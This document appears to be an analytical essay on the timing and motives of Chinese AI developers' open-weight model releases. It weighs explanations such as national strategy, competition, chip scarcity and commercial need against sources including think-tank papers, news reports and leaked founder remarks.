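# When and why Chinese AI developers release their models: the evidence on timing and motives

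## The developers, their releases and the claims about their motives

Chinese companies build some of the most capable large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many of these companies publish their models as files that anyone can download. The leading US companies mostly keep their best models on private servers. Observers disagree about why the Chinese companies publish so much and why a given model appears when it does. Some attribute the releases to a national strategy or a campaign against American rivals, and others to a shortage of chips and a need for customers. Some critics also think that the developers overlook the risks of advanced AI, or know about them and publish anyway. The main risks are loss of human control and help with mass-casualty or large-scale cyber attacks.

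### Open and closed models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict and produce text. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model for a fee. The difference matters most after release, because a developer can restrict or switch off a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

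*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a range of openness, from models nobody outside the company can use to weights posted under various licences. It notes that few developers also share training data and code. For that reason, the computer scientist James Landay insists in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weight and open source are different. Public discussion in China tends to treat them as the same. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, explains that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights, so official praise of open-source AI probably refers to little more than published weights.

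### The main developers

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. It published the weights of its V4 generation in April 2026 and took outside money for the first time that June, raising more than $7 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang repeatedly told investors that the company's aim remained artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round, of nearly $16 billion, included state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The registration records behind Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple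 Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the investors in that round, including the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, together hold 17.3 percent of the company.

The Qwen team belongs to the cloud computing arm of Alibaba, a listed technology group. Its most capable model, Qwen4-Max, came out in November 2026 and is closed. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the top "Max" line whose weights Alibaba published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. Alibaba therefore closed the line three months after first opening it, which is a smaller break than Stan (2026) suggests by contrasting Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba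 launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. Its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open. The company's investors include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put its valuation at $50 billion. New rules from Chinese regulators required Moonshot to unwind an overseas holding structure before it could file for a stock market listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

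Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University. Meinhardt and colleagues name Alibaba, Tencent and state entities among its funders. By September 2026 it had a market capitalisation of $66 billion. Its leading models of 2025, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, were open.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and MiniMax, a startup, also have their own model families. The Stanford brief counts both among the developers pursuing open models, but a developer can publish small models and still keep its flagship closed, as Alibaba now does.

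There are many more developers than these six. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and describes them as competing with one another as hard as they do with foreign rivals. That is a good reason to distrust any claim that "China" released a model. The rivals do share owners, though. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Alibaba has funded two companies whose models compete with Qwen.

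### How open release became common practice

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese companies hurried to produce their own models. Many started from Llama, the open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023, or copied its architecture.

Chinese developers' own early releases were often only partly open. Alibaba's licences limited some of its Qwen2.5 models of 2024 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, released that December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its MIT License lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. R1's ability and low cost surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market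 value in US stock market history. DeepSeek still relied partly on Meta's work, building R1's smaller versions on Llama 3 as well as on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Other companies followed within months. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a permissive licence in April 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 the same month. By September Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

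Meinhardt and colleagues attribute part of this spread to competition: once some developers gave away strong models on permissive terms, the rest came under pressure to do the same. If companies imitate one another, a whole industry can turn to open release without instructions from anyone, so widespread open release is weak evidence of a common plan. The practice is also not universal, and Qwen4-Max is an exception.

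### One model, several release dates

A model can have at least four release dates. The developer may offer a preview, open the model to paying users, publish the weights, and declare a version final. These steps can happen on the same day or months apart.

Moonshot sells access to its models before it releases the weights. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The next model followed a similar pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced paid access on 23 October and weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights had been released. Alibaba gave a limited group a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and opened the service to everyone on 16 November, but it has given no date for releasing the weights.

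DeepSeek reversed the order with V4, publishing the weights along with the preview, which its own release list dates to 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). At the end of June the company promised the final version for the middle of July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It released the final versions of the smaller V4-Flash on 31 July and the larger V4-Pro on 13 August.

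The choice among these dates can greatly change a result such as the capability lag, the time between a leading US model and a Chinese model that performs about as well. If a US company had released a model on 24 January 2026 and V4 matched it, the lag would be 90 days counting to the preview and 201 days counting to the final V4-Pro. The preview and the final version are also different models. Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版发布 智能体基准测试远超V4-Pro预览版* (2026) reported that the final V4-Flash far outscored the preview of the larger V4-Pro on tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. An analyst who pairs the final score with the April preview date makes DeepSeek look faster than it was.

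When testing claims about political timing, checking more release dates produces more coincidental matches. If one day in five falls close to a summit, tariff decision or rival launch, a single release date has a 20 percent chance of looking meaningful by accident. With four independent dates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. Real release dates are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but an analyst still has to decide what kind of date counts before looking for matches.

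Missed deadlines, like DeepSeek's, also make it harder to infer motives from release dates. If a company picks a date for its effect and then slips by two weeks or more, the promised date is better evidence of its intentions than the actual one. Small dating errors also matter when the supposed coincidence is a matter of days. For the V3 update of March 2025, DeepSeek's list gives the 25th and the Stanford brief gives the 24th.

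The right date to use depends on the question. Outsiders can usually first measure a model when paid access opens. For severe risks, the date the developer publishes the weights matters most, because after that it can't control who uses the model or how.

### What "strategic" can mean

A release is strategic if the developer chooses its date or openness for the effect on rivals, governments or markets, and not only because the model is ready. People use "strategic" to mean at least three different things.

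One explanation is that companies publish weights to serve national policy, because the Chinese state wants its technology to spread and wants to be seen as the country that shares. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and the *People's Daily* article presents open weights as a cheap way for developing countries to obtain advanced AI. If policy drives releases, companies should publish even when doing so loses them sales, and they should change course together when officials do.

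"Strategic" can also simply mean trying to beat competitors, as it would for any company. Bloomberg presented Qwen4-Max this way in its headline, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The headline mentions only US rivals, but Alibaba compared the model with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as well as an American model. If developers are competing in this way, they should release models close to their rivals' launches, including those of Chinese rivals, and cut prices, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

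The most suspicious claim is that developers conceal or hold back ability, for instance by keeping a stronger model in-house while they publish a weaker one. Closed weights are not evidence of this, because anyone who pays can test a closed model such as Qwen4-Max. An announced reduction in ability is not evidence either, because a company that wanted to hide something would be unlikely to announce it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. Better evidence would be independent tests that find more ability than the developer disclosed, or a sudden jump in ability that its earlier models do not explain.

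These explanations can conflict, because a decision that serves the company may not serve the state's message. Eleven days after Alibaba launched its best model as a closed product, *People's Daily* praised open weights as the Chinese way.

### What "unaware" can mean

The claim that Chinese developers are careless about general AI risks is similarly ambiguous. A developer is unaware if the people who decide on releases do not consider these risks at all. It is aware but unconcerned if they know the arguments but think them wrong or irrelevant to their own models, perhaps because stronger models already exist elsewhere. It is aware and accepting if they believe the danger is real but release anyway because falling behind seems worse.

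It is already hard to argue that Chinese developers are unaware of some hazards. The 2025 Kimi K2 technical report had a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek later published a 12-page safety report on R1. Stan reports that Alibaba removed data meant to boost attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These steps show that the companies know about the hazards they address, but not that they have thought about loss of human control. The steps could also be a response to outside criticism as easily as to conviction.

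It is harder to tell an unconcerned developer from an accepting one, because both may release the same model on the same day. Cases in which a developer's own tests gave it a reason to stop are useful here. An unconcerned developer would probably run few such tests, or argue in public that the results do not matter. An accepting developer would know about the bad result and release the model anyway.

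### Inferring motives from records

Outsiders cannot observe these companies' motives, and a company may have several at once. Its founder may want general intelligence, its investors may want a return, and it may need officials' approval to list on a stock market. Public statements are weak evidence because a company has reasons to tell each audience what it likes to hear. Researchers therefore have to infer motives from records, and a record is useful only if different motives would have produced a different record.

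By itself, publishing weights is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this makes commercial sense because other companies then run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could. Publishing the weights is also consistent with Xi's call for sharing.

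Cases where a company stops publishing are more informative. A commercial motive would give Alibaba reason to close its best model sooner than Moonshot, because Alibaba owns a large cloud business and can serve its customers itself. It did so in November 2026. But Alibaba already owned that business in August, when it published Qwen3.8-Max.

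## The view that releases serve a national strategy

Many politicians in Washington regard Chinese open-weight releases as part of a national strategy. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Despite a 2012 warning from Congress, small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee also thinks China has begun to benefit from its investment. Alibaba's decision to make Qwen4-Max a closed model that month is consistent with this view, but it is equally consistent with a company wanting customers to pay.

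*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a congressional commission on China, describes two ways the state could gain from releases. Developers around the world download Chinese models, improve them and share the results, which other Chinese companies can use. Factories and robot makers in China also run the models and collect data from machines, which helps to train better models. The government supports both. Its 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms, and several provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. A 2026 article in the party journal Qiushi, which chinapolicy cites, described open source as a way to "concentrate collective force".

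Luong notes that this support coincided with fast growth in the number of Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. Over the same years, the number of American open models rose from 213 to 622. US developers therefore added more open models than Chinese developers (409 against 305), although the US government had no policy of promoting them for most of that time.

### The Takshashila Institution's five factors

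The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, has published a more detailed account, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). The paper describes five factors that reinforce one another, some of them motives of the state and others of the companies.

Low training cost is a company motive for release, because a developer that spent little on a model gives up little by publishing it. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the low cost partly to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and partly to designs that use only a fraction of the model for each query. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, which excludes the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and Gregory Allen pointed out in his testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek* (2025), that even this sum excludes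 hundreds of earlier experiments. Kotasthane and colleagues also estimate that a frontier open model costs about $200 million to train in 2026, so a developer that releases one gives up much more.

Geopolitical prestige is mainly a state motive. A strong open model shows other governments that they can manage without American suppliers. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state took part in DeepSeek's breakthrough, but they think the worldwide praise for R1 made officials less inclined to restrict such models. Founders can want prestige too. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that it earned his company respect.

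Undermining American companies' business model can serve either a national or a commercial strategy. Kotasthane and colleagues treat it as competitive strategy, which a company can pursue without considering the national interest. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described the competitive reasoning in March 2024, before his company opened its Kimi models. He said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it to stir things up. After Moonshot published Kimi K2, he gave another reason, which was that startups could build specialised products on it and so bring Moonshot more customers.

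State policy lets China absorb the costs, but this ability is not really a motive. Capital controls keep household savings in state-owned banks, which gives the government cheap money to direct into industry. Provinces also offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model. The cheap money attracts too many companies, as it did in solar panels. By early 2026 developers had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator. The companies undercut one another until free models become normal, and this competition could produce open weights even if no official wanted them.

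Selling infrastructure is a motive for companies that own cloud services, because free models increase the use of AI and customers then need servers to run it. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that Alibaba benefits from open source in this way, and its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to September 2025. The state has a similar interest, because more AI use abroad could raise demand for Chinese solar panels and power projects. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot gain much less because they have no large cloud business.

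Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that Chinese openness has more reasons behind it than it needs, so it should last even if one disappears. Because several of these factors could produce the same releases alone, it is also hard to show that any particular one matters. Some of them rest on conflicting assumptions. If training is cheap, the state's capacity to absorb large costs matters little. The prestige explanation also assumes a deliberate policy, which isn't needed if the releases result from overinvestment.

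They also quote Luong's paper as calling the approach "a coherent doctrine" rather than a second-best answer to chip controls. Luong is more cautious in the introduction, calling it "an open question" whether the approach reflects strategic preference or adaptation to necessity.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect the state to begin restricting releases around late 2028. By then, they think, the industry will have shrunk to five to eight large companies, foreign customers will depend on Chinese clouds, and open models from other countries will hold prices down without China's help. Alibaba closed its best model about two years earlier, when they judge that most foreign customers could still leave easily. On their reasoning, the state had little to gain from closing it so early, so Alibaba probably acted for its own reasons.

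### Chip controls, chipmakers and standards

Cheung and Wang (2026) see a more active role for the state. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, they call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy".

Part of the argument for this view is that open weights are a hedge against US chip controls. China has far less computing power than the United States, as founders of Chinese AI companies admit. If China publishes its models, programmers elsewhere can test and improve them on their own machines, which the chip controls do not prevent. US law does not restrict the weights either. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. The hedge is only partial,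 because outside programmers can adapt a finished model or make it cheaper to run but do not supply the chips DeepSeek needs to train the next one.

Cheung and Wang also argue that published weights help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia owes part of its dominance to CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run models on its chips. If Huawei's engineers can study the exact model that customers want, they can write software that runs it quickly on Huawei chips. Allen suggested in 2025 that programmers' enthusiasm for DeepSeek could help CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, although a company like DeepSeek would probably need several years to move all its work to CANN.

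This gives China a good reason to share models with its own chipmakers, but a weaker one to publish them. DeepSeek could give Huawei the weights privately. Publishing them also lets outside programmers contribute, but that helps Huawei only if enough of them use its chips.

On security, Cheung and Wang similarly argue that a bank or military unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and that no supplier can cut it off. A private licence that included the weights would provide the same benefits.

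The argument about standards does require foreign users. In July 2026, 29 countries joined the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which aims to help developing countries use AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, except that China offers models instead of loans. They quote an article by the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who want China to offer open models as a "digital public good". Zhang and Xu predict that countries that accept the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it is more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. Guangfei Yang of Dalian University of Technology also argues that openness helps China shape industry standards.

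A downloaded model does not contain regulations, so this influence would have to be indirect. If a health ministry built its software on Qwen, for example, its engineers would learn Qwen's tools and data formats, its later purchases would have to work with them, and officials would write safety tests around the existing system. Singapore has taken something like the first step by basing a recent model from its national AI programme on Qwen.

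In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the AI entrepreneur who writes as bturtel doubts that users would be stuck. Moving from Windows to Linux meant rewriting software, but language models all accept ordinary language, and a programmer can often replace one with another by changing a single setting. This argument is convincing for a simple chatbot, but an organisation that has trained a model further on its own data would have to repeat the training and might have to move to different servers. Kotasthane and colleagues count these as real switching costs but judge that dependence on Chinese systems is still at an early stage.

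The article by Zhang and Xu is good evidence that Chinese scholars have considered the strategy. But it appeared in a university journal, and it does not show that officials adopted the idea or that any developer released a model because of it.

### The claim that free models undercut American laboratories

Some commentators think China gives models away to damage American AI companies. Gary Marcus, in *Could China devastate the US without firing a shot?*, quotes the business commentator Scott Galloway's prediction that Chinese developers will flood the market with cheap models, "acting under the direction and encouragement of the CCP", so that America's huge investment in AI does not pay off. Fortune (2026) reports that others call this "dumping", a term for selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Fortune itself argues that US policies forced Chinese companies to offer cheap, open models.

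In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson describes China's strategy as "commoditize your complements". A complement is a product that people use with another. Fuel is a complement to cars, so car makers benefit if fuel becomes cheap. China leads in manufacturing and robotics, so it would benefit if the AI that runs its machines became cheap, and American AI companies would lose income.

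The plan can work only if Chinese models are good enough, though not necessarily the best, for tasks that customers now pay American companies to do. Fortune cites tests in which DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and cost 60 percent less per task. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries.

The strategy also depends on customers switching to Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, in July 2026. The ranking counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than spending, and developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to compare suppliers. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 percent of visits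 to language-model websites in August 2025, but that figure is older and excludes companies that use models through an API.

American companies must then cut prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and the price of another model, Terra, by 20 percent, while Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes these decisions to Chinese competition.

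Thompson thinks people exaggerate the threat. American companies can charge high prices because they don't have enough chips to meet demand, and he doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, but K3 reportedly needs many more tokens to reach an answer. If it needs twice as many, its output costs the same per answer.

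For the strategy to work, price cuts must also reduce American companies' income, which is not certain. After an 80 percent cut, a company needs five times the sales to earn the same revenue, and cheaper AI might attract that much use. Profits are harder to protect because each additional answer costs money to produce. A company that charges $1 for a task and spends 10 cents running the model earns 90 cents. If the price falls to 20 cents, it earns 10 cents, so it needs nine times the sales to make the same profit before its other costs. Thompson expects the leading American companies to make up for lower prices with higher volume once they have enough chips.

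For the strategy to work, the loss of income must then slow American research. Axios points out that the stock market valuations OpenAI and Anthropic hope for depend on advanced AI staying scarce and profitable. Falling prices could therefore make it harder for them to raise money even before their revenue falls. Google is less vulnerable because it can pay for research with income from its other businesses.

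Even if all of this happens, the releases count as a strategy only if someone intended it. Moonshot would gain little by publishing a model solely to hurt OpenAI, because it would pay for the training while DeepSeek and Alibaba would benefit from a weaker OpenAI for free. A government could solve this problem by compensating Moonshot, so the claim that the Communist Party directs the campaign needs evidence of payments or instructions. Galloway provides neither in the passage Marcus quotes, and he begins with what he would say if he were advising Xi Jinping. Bturtel makes a more modest claim, comparing free models to China's subsidised manufacturing and arguing that they make life harder for American developers "whether intentional or not".

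### Claims of coordinated dates and hidden models

Another claim is that Chinese developers choose their release dates together, or that officials choose for them. It became popular in January 2025, when several companies released models within a few weeks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, noted that R1 came out in President Trump's first week in office and wrote that this "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American AI and in US export controls (FDD, 2025). CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also mentions the "coordination of these releases".

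*DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lionel Lim, 2025) reported that analysts saw "coordinated psyops", or psychological operations, against American announcements such as the $500 billion Stargate project. Ray Wang of Constellation Research told Lim that DeepSeek's cheap model was "obviously a psyops", but he mainly argued that nobody could reach general intelligence with such methods, which is not evidence that companies agreed on release dates. Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC said that China needed to reinforce its position after the American announcements, but that it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for the Lunar New Year holiday.

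R1 also came out a day before Trump announced Stargate, so it was not a response to Stargate unless DeepSeek knew about it in advance. Only a longer record of release dates could show whether officials coordinated the releases or companies were hurrying to publish before the same holiday.

There is less support for the claim that developers hold back stronger models. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) reported in April that MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and others had delayed publishing weights and explained the delays in very similar words. The article suggests government pressure as one possible reason. But the companies had acknowledged the models and promised to publish them later, so they were not hiding them. Companies that face the same chip shortage, or want to sell access before giving a model away, could easily delay at the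 same time.

Kotasthane and colleagues describe a form of withholding that would be harder to notice. A developer could publish weights that reason well and keep back the parts that let the model use tools or process images, while selling those abilities through its API. They present this as a restriction the government might introduce.

### Did the policy cause the releases?

All these arguments are open to the objection that the Chinese government can benefit from open models without having caused companies to release them. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that Beijing may be amplifying the trend "without having initiated it". Cheung and Wang concede that companies have their own reasons, and cite Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai. Li said that the company kept its flagship closed in 2024 but changed its mind after R1 showed how famous an open model could make its developer. Li also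 said that openness was the only way into the American market, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API. If Li is right, Z.ai would probably have opened its models without encouragement from the state.

The clearest evidence that the state caused a release would be a document or reliable witness showing that officials told a company to publish a model it wanted to keep closed, or to publish on a certain day. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Their accounts don't show whether they were under pressure to open them, which they would have had little reason to mention at a conference where Xi had praised open source.

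Funding would also be good evidence if a company received it for publishing weights and would lose it by keeping them closed. Cheap electricity does not meet this test, because Alibaba can use it for closed models too. The government's 2025 "AI+" plan comes closer, because it sets goals for how many open models China should have at different levels of performance and includes some funding for them, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025). Researchers would still need to find a company that would have kept a model closed without the money.

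A sudden change of plan after an official signal would be weaker evidence, but outsiders can observe it more easily. Alibaba had stopped publishing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, but within days of Xi's speech it promised to publish those of Qwen3.8-Max. Thompson suspects the speech changed Alibaba's mind. But Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 and promised its weights in the same week, so Alibaba could have been responding to a competitor. Records of when Alibaba made the decision might settle the question. If the speech was the reason, its influence did not last long, because Alibaba kept its next flagship closed four months later.

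## The view that scarce computing power and commercial need drive releases

Chinese developers may release their models because they want customers but lack the computing power to serve them all. On this view, DeepSeek and Moonshot would release much the same models even if the government had no position on open weights, and the release dates would depend mostly on when the companies' chips finished training the models. People inside the companies have described both pressures in some detail.

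### How few chips the companies have

The fullest account comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, but an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. Individual figures may still be wrong. Editors at 虎嗅网, a Chinese business site, warn in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) that software transcribed the recording and did not distinguish between speakers.

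Liang told the investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI came down to computing power, including the difference in talent, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments. His estimate of how far behind China is changed within a single answer in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, from 6 to 12 months, to 12 to 18 months, and finally to two years. He added that "we" had done the work with a twentieth of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang take this to mean that China has only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. In the Chinese text, Liang seems to be talking about how much computing power the work took, so the figure is partly a boast about efficiency.

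Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He estimated that training a model as large as the largest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000, or 8 percent of the number needed, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. More money would not quickly solve the shortage. DeepSeek was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), but Liang said his purchasing department would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion that year.

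Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was telling investors what he needed their money for. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had less to gain when he said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all, in performance or in computing power. Both claims are supported by an estimate, cited by Cheung and Wang, that the four biggest American technology groups spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents spent less than $40 billion. US export controls are therefore only part of the cause of the shortage, as Liang acknowledged.

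The shortage will probably last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to remain behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade even if it delivers every chip it has planned. If scarce chips are a main reason for publishing weights, they should still be one in 2028, when Kotasthane and colleagues expect the state to start restricting releases.

### Letting other companies run the model

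A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it for users. A startup often has to split one supply between serving current customers and training its next model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists this difficulty among the reasons for open release.

Moonshot ran into this problem days after launching Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights), and halted new subscriptions. *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) both attributed the halt to demand exceeding the company's computing power.

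Publishing the weights costs a company very little when more people want to subscribe than it can serve. Suppose Moonshot can serve 100,000 subscribers and 150,000 people want to subscribe. If K3 is closed, the other 50,000 go to a competitor. If the weights are public, those people can use K3 through another company that has spare chips. Some of Moonshot's subscribers may also move to that company, but people on the waiting list will take their places. Moonshot starts to lose income only when it has more capacity than customers.

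Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once the weights were out. He told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it. The timing supports his caution. When Moonshot closed subscriptions, it had already announced that it would publish the weights, so it did not decide in response to the queue, although it may well have foreseen one.

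A shortage of chips is also a better explanation for using outside hosts than for publishing the weights. Moonshot could have licensed K3 privately to a few cloud companies and charged each of them. Instead it published the weights, but under a licence that, according to Webster, seeks a share of revenue from outside companies that sell access to the model. Publication lets any host start without negotiating, and it makes the developer better known.

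### DeepSeek's low prices

DeepSeek fits the hosting explanation less well, because Liang does not expect outside hosts to make money from its models. He told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. At that rate, a server that lasts five years earns back its cost six times, which is probably what Liang meant by a sixfold profit. He said that other companies have higher costs and cannot profit at that price, so open weights do not reduce DeepSeek's income. But a host that cannot profit has little reason to take on the customers DeepSeek cannot serve.

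DeepSeek seems to have used prices to limit demand instead. It first priced V4 high because it feared attracting too many users, then cut the price to a quarter of that level, according to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). In June it announced special prices for peak hours. Liang said that changing DeepSeek's prices would barely affect how much people used its models, which is hard to reconcile with pricing V4 high to limit demand. He may have been thinking of different models or price ranges.

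If demand really responds so little to price, DeepSeek could double its prices and nearly double its API revenue. Liang said that he chose not to maximise profit, and that a developer charging a hundred times its costs would lose customers to hosts charging twenty times. Open weights therefore limit what DeepSeek can charge, and they leave its income unaffected only because Liang wants to keep prices low anyway.

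He also told the investors that openness gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the team together, and that the team's stability was the one interest he could not compromise on. He promised to publish even DeepSeek's strongest models because he saw no benefit in closing them, and his only worry was that others might not manage to run them. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) collects these remarks. He criticised other companies for treating openness as something forced on them and said that Z.ai's version of it was not quite the same as his. Investors want to hear that giving a product away does no harm, so his claim about income deserves some suspicion. His statement that DeepSeek was still far from turning fully to commerce is more believable, since it was not an obvious way to please them.

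DeepSeek nevertheless needs income. Liang said that if it could earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, it would already have something of a commercial base. "We are, after all, a company," he said in Momentum Asia's translation, adding that the government would not give him a single cent. A national AI investment fund did put 1 billion yuan into the funding round, but that was only about 2 percent of the total. Liang himself contributed 20 billion.

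### Winning customers who distrust a Chinese service

Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, gives a more conventional commercial explanation for the company's switch to open weights after R1. In *The Z.ai Playbook*, a November 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Li summed up the reasoning as "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it".

American customers are part of the market. Companies that refuse to use a Chinese API can still run a published model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who took part in the interview, said he could not sign up for the API at work but used several Chinese models there.

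Open weights solve a similar problem in China, where some companies refuse to send data to any outside supplier, including Alibaba and Z.ai, and need a model they can install on their own machines. The newsletter AI Proem's interview with Z.ai also covers state-owned companies' refusal to use APIs. A reputation abroad also helps domestic sales. Li said that Z.ai used to neglect the global market because it thought it had to sell directly to Chinese businesses, but that those businesses pay attention to how a model performs abroad.

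Z.ai then has to earn money from a model that its customers can get for free. Li said customers often ask why they should pay for Z.ai's service. The company tries to offer faster answers and extra tools such as search. It also sells a monthly coding subscription, which Li found makes users less likely to leave. Li thinks winning over 5 percent of the users of Anthropic's Claude would give Z.ai a huge market.

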